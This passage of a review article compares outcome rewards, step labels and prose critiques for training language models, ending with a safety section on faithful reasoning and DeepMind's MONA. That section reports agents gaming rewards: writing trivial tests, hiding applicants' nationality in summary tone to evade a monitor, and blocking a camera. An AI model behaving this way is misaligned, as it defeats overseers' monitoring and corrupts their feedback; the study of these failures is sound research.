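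The difference may arise because the error-finding test uses fixed solutions, while a policy in training keeps finding new ways to get high scores from its judge. A judge that works through each step may be harder to exploit. Consistent with this, Ye and Benton's policy quickly learned to exploit a score-only reward model.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The training curves show a 7.1-point gap on three tests, but the final results show a 3.1-point gap, and on two of those tests the better policy answered only one more question correctly.

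Rahman and colleagues also tested location by using the judge's step verdicts to decide which tokens received credit. Steps judged incorrect lost credit in a failed attempt, steps judged correct gained it in a successful one, and all other steps got 0. If the pens attempt had a credit of −0.25, "4 + 6 = 10" would keep that penalty and "10 − 5 = 5" would get 0. Accuracy on the three tests rose from 41.1% to 44.0%.

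Two other ways of using the step verdicts didn't help. One left the result almost unchanged, at 41.2%. The other rewarded the share of correct steps and did worse than using the final verdict alone, because the policy split simple operations into many steps. Location can help a policy even after words have improved the judge, but the benefit depends on how training uses the step verdicts.

### From a critique to marked phrases

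A critique can be converted into locations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, do this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o critiques an answer, then quotes the phrases that the critique supports marking as good or poor.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learns to write both the critique and the quotations.
3. During reinforcement learning, the reward model marks each new answer. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and all others get 0.
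4. PPO uses these token rewards to update the policy.

Leaving out PPO's refinements, the update is

g = Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where δₜ is the reward for token t and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the token more probable. For the pens problem, the critique might say that the model should have multiplied but was right to take away 5. The reward model could then quote "4 + 6" as poor and "- 5" as good. Training would make the addition less probable and the subtraction more probable, even though the final answer is wrong.

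The study compared this method with several others, using policies with 8 billion parameters. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to a reference model's.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (pass@1) | Open questions (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
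| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| PPO with step labels | 0.254 | 60.3% | Not tested |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad without critiques | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

This table compares imitation of refinements, step labels and overall scores, which few studies do. But each method used different feedback, so the table compares complete training systems rather than kinds of feedback alone. The last task has no step labels because its answers had no clear steps to label.

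The fifth row is a better test of whether the words matter. In this version, GPT-4o marked phrases without writing a critique first. Both versions gave the policy only token rewards, so any benefit from the critiques must have come from better marking. On summaries, the marking of poor phrases was only slightly more accurate with critiques (95.7%) than without (92.9%), but on code, the policy trained without critiques performed worse than the starting model.

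Labelling about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of 30% lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.196, almost the same as its value before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels were on function words that had little to do with the summary's quality. Using human feedback instead of GPT-4o's gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, so the method isn't limited to critiques from a model.

The reward model's marks for poor tokens often differed from GPT-4o's. On code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's marks. On open questions, only 46% did, and it missed 78% of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. The policy still improved on these questions, perhaps because the marks for good phrases were more reliable.

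With a model as the critic, Text2Grad cost Wang and colleagues less than half a cent per annotated example, and training took 9% to 11% longer than ordinary PPO. They didn't test the same critiques and marks with the location removed, for example by adding up the token rewards and giving the total at the end. That test would show how much of the gain over PPO comes from location.

### Checking a judge's reasons

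Prose feedback can improve a reward even when nobody marks a location in the answer. A judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it can often be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges' critiques with human ones and finds this problem even in strong models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where its verdict was right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%.

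The proposed training method gives a judge extra reward if its reasons match a human's. Another model extracts the main points from both critiques and computes

S = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's points that the human also made, and R is the share of the human's points that the judge found. The reward is then:

| Judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
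| Right verdict, S of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, S above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

Suppose the human made two points and the judge made three. If one matches, P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and S is 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus. If two match, S is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus λ, which is at most 1.

The human critique makes this check much more reliable. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Since only part of the training data had human critiques, a second reward model learned to predict the bonus for the rest, and needed continual updates as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

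With the same model and training pairs, the judge trained with the critique-matching bonus averaged 63.4% on seven tests, and the judge trained without it averaged 61.6%. (The paper reports 64.8% for the judge with the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when each judge supplied rewards for training a policy. The policy trained with the critique-matching judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. The bonus made each training step 26% slower for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one.

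The reward still needs to depend on the verdict. Rewarding good reasons even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that judges were better when the reward depended on both the reasons and the verdict. When the reward depended on reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

### How well controlled the comparisons are

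The table shows which parts of each comparison stayed the same. "Critic" means whoever supplied the feedback, and "model" means the model that learned from it.

| Comparison | What it tests | Data | Model | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Location | Same | Same | Same |
| Wu and colleagues, questions | Location and error types | Different annotations | Same | Same workers |
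| Gao and colleagues, PRM | Explanations in training | Extra examples | Same | GPT-4 added |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Reasoning before scoring | 8,000 labels against 712,000 | Same | Reasoning model added |
| Rahman and colleagues, judges | Explanations with step verdicts | Same | Same | Same |
| Rahman and colleagues, credit | Location | Same | Same | Same |
| Wang and colleagues, no critiques | Critiques before marking | Same answers | Same | Same |
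| Wang and colleagues, other methods | Whole training systems | Different | Same | Different |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Matching human reasons | Critiques added | Same | People added |

The well-controlled comparisons show that both words and location can help. Location helped policies directly in the toxicity experiment and in one of the three methods Rahman and colleagues tried. Words helped mainly by improving the judge or the marking, because the policies in these studies received only numbers.

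None of these comparisons shows whether words or locations matter more. The toxicity experiment tested only locations and the critique-matching experiment tested only words, and their gains can't be ranked because they are on different scales. Maniparambil and colleagues came closest by separating the effects of quotation and explanation within a critique, but they measured a training signal, not a trained policy.

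### The missing experiment

A direct test would collect an outcome verdict, a prose critique, step labels and prose remarks on steps for each answer. The same annotators would work in all four formats, but each would see a given answer only once, because someone who has already found the error while labelling steps can write a critique of it much faster.

An experiment can equalize the feedback budget by number of answers or by hours of work. Equal numbers of answers show how useful each piece of feedback is, while equal hours show how useful the feedback is for the money spent on it. If a verdict took 2 minutes and a critique 6, 100 hours would produce 3,000 verdicts or 1,000 critiques. Both comparisons are needed because the format that is more useful per answer may be less useful per hour.

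The training method also has to stay the same, which is difficult because most methods work with only one feedback format. Self-distillation is a good candidate because the self-teacher's prompt could contain "The answer is wrong", "Step 1 is incorrect", a full critique or a remark on step 1, with no other change. A second round could use the best available method for each format, in case self-distillation works better with prose.

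With made-up results, the trained policies' accuracy without feedback might be:

| | No prose | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 50% | 55% |
| Step | 56% | 58% |

Location adds 6 points without prose and 3 with it, or 4.5 on average. Prose adds 5 points to whole-answer feedback and 2 to step feedback, or 3.5 on average. Each helps less when the other is present, as one would expect if critiques often reveal the location anyway. To check this, the researchers could add a fifth group that trains on the same critiques with every reference to a particular step removed.

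The test set would need to be much larger than those in most of these studies. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models near 50% accuracy, with an 80% chance of success, takes roughly 10,000 questions per model if each answers a different set. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but 30 competition problems are still far too few. Each version should also get several training runs from different random starting points, so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for an effect of the feedback.

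## Which tasks suit which feedback

No experiment has compared every kind of feedback on the same task, so developers have to choose partly by looking at the task itself. Five questions matter most:

- Does the answer divide into steps? A worked solution does, but a short poem doesn't.
- Can a judge assess a step before seeing the end? "4 + 6 = 10" is plainly a bad start to the pens problem, while the opening of a story may make sense only in hindsight.
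- Is there a reliable check on the outcome, such as an answer key or a set of tests?
- Are errors local, like a wrong operator, or spread over the whole, like a dull plot?
- How scarce are people or models that can judge the work?

### When an outcome check is enough

Uesato and colleagues propose that outcome feedback generally suits tasks with a reliable and complete evaluation metric, and that process feedback suits the rest. In chip design, for example, a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, whereas feedback on each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. In question answering, by contrast, users can't easily rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

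Completeness is the harder requirement to meet. An answer key for arithmetic is reliable, but it doesn't check the working, so it is complete only if nobody needs the working. An answer key may be enough for a calculator, but a tutor needs more because students read the steps.

The rule doesn't account for how fast a model learns. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, even when the check is perfect. If an attempt takes 60 actions, it is hard to tell from one score which actions helped. Feedback on steps can therefore help even when a complete metric exists. The rule also works less well for tasks that have neither a metric nor steps that anyone can judge separately.

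Either kind of feedback is practical for arithmetic and algebra, the easiest cases, because the steps are clear, errors can be traced to particular steps, answer keys exist and many people can judge the work. But step labels clearly did better only on competition problems.

### Proofs

A proof has steps but usually no short answer to compare with a key, and only an expert can judge a hard proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a whole proof, describes its problems in prose and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0.

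Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs to provide the verifier's training data. If the mathematician's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output had the right format.

This reward has a loophole because it ignores the prose. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fifth step divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary gap in the second step still gets full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second-level judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians provided the training scores for this too. The verifier's reward then became

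R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_score is the earlier reward and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. A correct score with invented reasons now earns little or nothing. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose approval the verifier was trained to win, so they may overstate the improvement.

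The researchers then used the verifier to train a proof generator, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Of the generator's reward, 76% depends on the proof's score and 24% on the assessment. If the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment's reasons, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
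| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for rating the flawed proof correct, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw. Without this training, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

The meta-verifier also reduced the need for experts, because checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier checked any problems they reported. The proof's label was the lowest score the verifier gave it, as long as the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

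The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

This is strong evidence that written assessments of whole proofs can support training. It partly fits Uesato and colleagues' rule, because the verifier judges the reasoning and not just a result. But the verifier scores the proof as a whole, so even a task made of steps doesn't necessarily need step labels. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether step labels would have worked better.

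### Code

Programs have a reliable outcome check if someone has written good tests. Running the tests also produces text, such as error messages, with little extra effort. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation with this text beat outcome rewards alone.

A model still has to interpret the text a tool returns. Tayal and colleagues warn that it can receive accurate output and blame the wrong cause. For example, a program may crash on line 40 because a function on line 12 returned an empty list, but the error message may mention only line 40.

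*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a compromise between prose and a fixed list of error types for repairs to large software projects. A model writes new criteria for each problem, such as which files the agent should change and whether it avoids repeating useless checks. Each criterion has a rule in prose, a structured target and a weight. These criteria can fit the task better than a fixed list if the model writes them correctly.

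### Database queries

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Queries consist of clauses, such as SELECT, which names the information to return, and WHERE, which sets conditions. Most mistakes are small. In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) found that more than 78% of one system's wrong queries were within three edits of the correct one.

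Many people who know what they want from a database can't read SQL. The researchers therefore used templates to explain each query step by step in plain English, and asked ten crowd workers with no SQL knowledge to write corrections of at most 15 tokens. In one example, a system was asked to find locations with "film" in their names and returned the addresses. The feedback was "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations."

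Each annotation took about 6 minutes. The workers recognised 96.4% of the correct queries as correct, and in a sample of 200 corrections, 81.5% fully described how to fix the query. Explaining the output in familiar terms can evidently make it much easier to find competent judges.

*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) then trained a model to turn these corrections into edits. For the "film" query, the edits would remove the address from the SELECT clause and add the location name. A program applies the edits, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the parts that were already right.

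| Information given to the correction model | Queries corrected |
|---|---|
| Everything | 41.2% |
| No written correction from a person | 19.8% |
| No plain-English explanation of the query | 26.8% |

The best earlier system corrected 25.2% of the queries. The model could fix a fifth of them without feedback, because it had learned the original system's usual mistakes, and twice as many with a person's prose feedback.

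This approach works best when there are few errors. Accuracy dropped sharply when a query needed more than two edits. One round of feedback raised overall accuracy by 20.3 points for a system initially right 41.3% of the time, but by only 4.3 points for one right 69.7% of the time. Better systems fail mostly on complex queries, where comments are probably harder to match to the part they refer to. *Correcting Semantic Parses with Natural Language through Dynamic Schema Encoding* (Glenn, Dakle and Raghavan, 2023) later reported improvements of up to 26% from one correction. In all these studies, the feedback was used to correct a particular query, not to train the model that wrote it.

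Text-to-SQL also has a good outcome check, since a program can run the query and compare its result with the correct query's. By Uesato and colleagues' rule, this should make feedback on steps unnecessary. Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested in *CAPER* whether feedback on clauses could still help. They created labels automatically by swapping correct clauses into wrong queries and damaging clauses in correct ones. They trained a process reward model on more than 90,000 pairs of clauses, then trained 9-billion-parameter policies with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on BIRD, a benchmark of difficult database questions.

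| Reward | One query | Majority vote of eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Result of running the query | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| Score for each token | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| Result plus a score for each clause | 63.6% | 69.6% |

Clause scores helped despite the reliable outcome check, because without them a query with one wrong condition gets the same 0 as one that is entirely wrong. Scoring individual tokens didn't help, because nobody can sensibly call a comma or an abbreviation right or wrong. The best unit of feedback is therefore not always the smallest. Ban and colleagues also report gains on the Spider benchmark, but some of the reward model's training data came from Spider's development questions, so BIRD is the cleaner test.

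The reward model identified the faulty clause in 84.5% of failed queries, and the model it was built from, with no special training, did so in 82.8% when asked to debug the queries. A general-purpose model may be good enough to locate errors in short, structured outputs like these.

Designers can also make steps easier to judge. *Reward-SQL* (2025) has the model build a query from a series of intermediate tables, so a program can run each part before the query is finished.

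### Summaries, stories and research plans

When a summary leaves out the ending, a reviewer can't mark the problem in any one sentence. Most of the critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected were about omissions like this. Similarly, a research plan can have flawless procedures and still address the wrong question.

These tasks also lack a reliable way to check the outcome. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context and preferences. They add that even expert judges may need help from a model when the work is at the limit of their own ability.

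Prose critiques are the natural choice for texts such as stories and summaries. In Ye and Benton's experiments, they made a better reward model for stories than scores alone did. The experiments didn't include step labels, so they don't show whether critiques work better than those. Some faults in these texts are confined to one sentence, such as an invented fact in a summary. Labeling that sentence may take less work than writing a critique and may be just as useful.

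### Long agent tasks

An agent's task can take dozens of actions, such as running commands or opening web pages. The outcome can often be checked, such as whether the agent bought the right product, but that check gives only one score for all the actions.

An agent's actions are harder to label than lines of algebra. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that actions are not clearly right or wrong, since an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. Their process reward model estimates each action's promise, Qₜ, the chance that the agent will succeed after taking it. They also train the model to predict progress, the change Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁.

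The researchers tested the model by having it choose which actions a 3-billion-parameter agent should pursue. In the widest search, the agent scored 76.0 on WebShop, an online shopping test, compared with 57.0 using an outcome reward model and 54.5 using a model of promise alone. In a simple grid world, promise alone did almost as well (89.1 against 89.8). These results come from searching for good actions, not from training the agent.

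#### Step credit without step labels

Outcomes can provide credit for individual actions if several attempts pass through the same situation. This is the idea behind GiGPO, a method introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). As *State2State* (2026) explains, GiGPO gives each action the credit

A = A(attempt) + ω A(step),

where the first term compares whole attempts, the second compares actions taken from the same state, and ω sets the balance. Suppose four attempts reach the same page of search results. Two open the first product and go on to succeed, while the other two open the second product and fail. Before any rescaling, opening the first product gets a step credit of +0.5 and opening the second gets −0.5, although nobody has labelled either action.

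This weakens the contrast between process and outcome feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, suggests that the difference may depend mainly on where in training credit is assigned to steps.

Step comparisons are noisy, and more step credit is not always better. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the weight of step credit for each action according to how unsure the model was when choosing it. This method had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a test with household tasks. *AttnSR* (2026) also reports that the benefit of step rewards depends on how training assigns them rather than on adding more.

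#### Prose feedback for agents

Written feedback on an agent's work can cover the whole attempt, every turn or only the turns that matter. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the model read the full record of a failed attempt, pick up to three turns that contributed to the failure and write a correction for each. Self-distillation then trains the model on only those turns. The table shows average success over four attempts for a model with 4 billion parameters. BFCL v3 tests calls to software functions, and AppWorld tests tasks in simulated apps.

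| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Prose feedback, whole attempt trained (SDPO) | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Rewards and written hints on every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Prose feedback on the first relevant turn | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Prose feedback on up to three relevant turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Giving feedback only on selected turns, rather than on every turn, also cut the time per training step from 85 to 37 seconds. The methods differ in the source of the feedback as well as in which turns receive it, since the per-turn hints came from the immediate result of each action and the selected corrections came from the whole record.

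A separate test by Yeo and colleagues better isolates the effect of location. They took one comment on each failed attempt and put it either at the start of a new attempt or just before the turn it concerned. On BFCL v3, success rose by 2.7 points with the comment at the start and by 8.7 points with it at the relevant turn. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. The wording was the same in both positions, so this is unusually direct evidence that the location of prose feedback matters, although the test changed the model's prompt and not its weights.

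The wording of the feedback also affected accuracy on BFCL v3. Accuracy was 41.9% when the researchers trained on written corrections and 36.3% when they trained on the tools' raw output. Corrections from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised accuracy to 48.6%.

Raw output is less useful partly because it describes what happened, not what the agent should have done. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) make it more useful by also training the agent to predict each action's output. An agent that can predict "this order has already shipped" presumably has less reason to try cancelling it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method beat SDPO by 6.4 points on a customer-service test and by 10.7 on AppWorld. It also beat GRPO, by 4.1 and 3.6 points, without using any rewards.

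GRPO beat SDPO by about 7 points on AppWorld, while SDPO was about 2 points ahead in Yeo and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models, and SDPO learned from raw tool output in one and written corrections in the other, so it is unclear whether text feedback alone generally trains agents better than outcome rewards.

Critiques of whole attempts can also help. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that writes a critique of an attempt and scores it, then used the critic to train an agent that answers questions by searching the web and using other tools.

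| Training signal | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Correctness and the critic's score | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Correctness, score and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% |

The critiques added 6.8 points on this version of GAIA, which has only about 100 questions, and 0.9 points on WebWalkerQA. The agent that received critiques also trained on its second attempts, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

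### Three hard cases

#### A harmless detour

A model might solve the pens problem by writing "4 × 6 = 24; 24 ÷ 6 = 4; 4 × 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19". The two middle lines are true but unnecessary. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators that a major mistake is a step that contains wrong information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Neither line fits this definition, so every line counts as correct, and a reward that adds up step scores would encourage more lines like these. An outcome reward would reinforce them along with the rest of the solution. They would get a progress score of about 0, and a critic could recommend leaving them out.

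It can be hard to tell whether an agent's step is a detour. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. A judge who looked only at the distance from the comment box would penalise this necessary step. A progress score rewards it, because logging in raises the chance of success. If the agent instead opens a useless page and goes back, its chance might fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and then return to 0.6, giving progress scores of −0.1 and +0.1.

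#### A wrong step that the model later corrects

Uesato and colleagues' labelling convention gives a correction the same label as the error it fixes, so training on these labels could discourage models from correcting themselves. An outcome reward, by contrast, reinforces the mistaken step as well as the correction. Labels that take corrections into account, as in Gan and colleagues' method, are the best fit. Yeo and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for mistakes only in failed attempts.

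#### Sound paragraphs, failed argument

An essay in favour of a new tram line might have one paragraph showing that the trams would run on time if the city closed the main street to cars, and another showing that drivers would lose little time if the street stayed open. Each paragraph is sound, but the city can't both close the street to cars and keep it open to them.

If two paragraphs of an essay each seem sound but rest on conflicting assumptions, a judge who labels paragraphs one at a time will accept both. A judge who has read the whole essay could mark the later paragraph as wrong, but that choice is arbitrary because the earlier one contributes equally to the conflict. A low score for the essay would be fair but would not show what is wrong. A prose critique can identify both paragraphs and describe the conflict between them. A fixed list of checks could also catch the problem, but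 only if someone had thought in advance to include a check for consistent assumptions.

### Matching feedback to the task

| Task property | Feedback it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, complete outcome check and regular successes | Outcome reward | Strong, especially in mathematics |
| Clear steps that a judge can assess early | Step labels | Strong for choosing between solutions, mixed for training a policy |
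| Good outcome check, but one score covers many decisions | Outcome reward plus feedback on steps | Moderate: gains in SQL and agent tasks, mostly with small models |
| Clear steps but no short answer, and few expert judges | Written assessment of the whole, with a check on the assessment | Moderate: excellent results from one system, but no comparison with step labels |
| A few local errors in a structured output | Short prose corrections that a model turns into edits | Moderate for fixing an answer, little evidence for training the original model |
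| Text available after each run or action | Text feedback, aimed at the turns that caused the failure | Moderate: promising results, but studies disagree about how text alone compares with outcome rewards |
| Steps whose value becomes clear only later | Estimates of progress, or feedback written after the whole attempt | Limited: few studies, and some test only search |
| Faults spread over the whole answer | Prose critique | Moderate that critiques help, weak that they beat other detailed feedback |

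## Whether feedback on steps makes reasoning more trustworthy

Some AI safety researchers favour feedback on steps for reasons other than accuracy and cost. They make three claims:

- Rewarding steps that people endorse leads to reasoning that people can follow.
- Judging each action without regard to later results removes a model's incentive to tamper with its feedback.
- These benefits come at no cost in performance.

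The evidence for these claims comes from different training methods, and a method that supports one claim may not support the others.

### Endorsed reasoning and faithful reasoning

Outcome rewards give credit for any route to the right answer, including the confused solution to the face-mask problem. A step grader is supposed to accept only steps that a person would approve of, so training on its scores should favour reasoning that people can check. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the study by Lightman and colleagues, presents this as a benefit for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Uesato and colleagues add that outcome rewards may favour strategies people can't understand if those are the easiest way to get a high score.

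Lightman and colleagues trained only reward models on step labels, so they didn't measure whether a policy's reasoning became easier to follow. Uesato and colleagues found fewer errors in reasoning traces with process-based training, but most of that difference came from demonstrations.

A more basic objection is that a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reasoning happens inside the network. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a person can endorse every step of a solution that isn't faithful.

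*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers can insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword the reasoning, replace it with meaningless tokens, or ask for an answer without it, and then check whether the answer changes. If someone changes the first line of a model's reasoning on the pens problem to "4 × 6 = 26" and the model still answers 19, it either corrected the mistake or never relied on that line.

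Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A teacher thinks the answer is 14". If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the rate at which reasoning models disclosed hints they had used was often 20% or less. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on their training than on their size. Such figures also vary with how faithfulness is judged, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues.

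Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites another 2026 study in which this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. That is a reason to look for alternatives to outcome rewards, but it doesn't show that step rewards are better. A step grader evaluates only the text, so it can reward a model for convincing steps that had no effect on the answer.

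How much faithfulness matters depends on the task. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, so a sound proof is useful even if it isn't faithful. But when a model recommends rejecting a loan, its stated reasons are useful only if they are the real ones. Reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems than in tests that give the model a hint. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation.

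### Removing the incentive to tamper

Tampering means corrupting the process that produces the feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations. It could learn to steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers could penalise this, but only if they noticed it, and gradual changes in someone's preferences are hard to detect.

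Suppose that users rate each action separately instead. The assistant could still steer the user, and this might raise later ratings, but it would get no reward for doing so because training wouldn't credit those ratings to the earlier action.

This argument requires more than a rating for each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as for its own, so an action that improves later ratings becomes more probable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state sᵢ, the two methods train an agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises different quantities:

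Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected sum of later rewards

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but training encourages only those whose value the overseer can see in advance.

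Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, an ordinary agent has something to gain from controlling later states and rewards, but a MONA agent does not. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

### DeepMind's experiments

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three environments that they designed to make tampering possible. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a description of a program, writes ten tests and then writes code to pass them. A judge rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The reward for the tests has a weight of 0.1 and the reward for the code has a weight of 1. With made-up scores, the first step might receive this credit:

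| First step | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit with ordinary training | Credit with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer it.

The table summarises the results in all three environments.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
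|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write good tests, then code that solves the problem | Wrote easy tests and code that failed better ones | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary and used it | Decided without using nationality |
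| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests had become trivial. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

In the loan data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that score. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor checked every summary for references to nationality and found almost nothing to penalise.

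To find out what the ordinary agent was doing, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had been describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Each summary looked acceptable, but its tone conveyed the information that the monitor was supposed to keep out. This is also direct evidence that endorsed reasoning can be unfaithful.

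In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. More generally, penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world where the researchers could study longer sequences of actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original project's published data. With a neural-network policy, ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

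In each environment, the main comparison gave both agents the same feedback, including rewards on individual steps, so step rewards alone didn't prevent tampering. In a discussion of the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025), one of the researchers explains that whether to give feedback on the process is largely separate from whether to pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

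Most of the reinforcement learning methods in earlier sections make only the first choice. For example, when developers add step scores to GRPO, every step also receives credit for the final outcome. The method Uesato and colleagues used with their PRM is closer to MONA because it treats each step as a separate task.

### Step scores that depend on outcomes

MONA also restricts where step scores can come from. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by giving it to a second, fixed model and checking whether that model made the right decision. Although the agent received no credit for later steps, it again learned to tamper by conveying nationality through tone, because this led the second model to better decisions.

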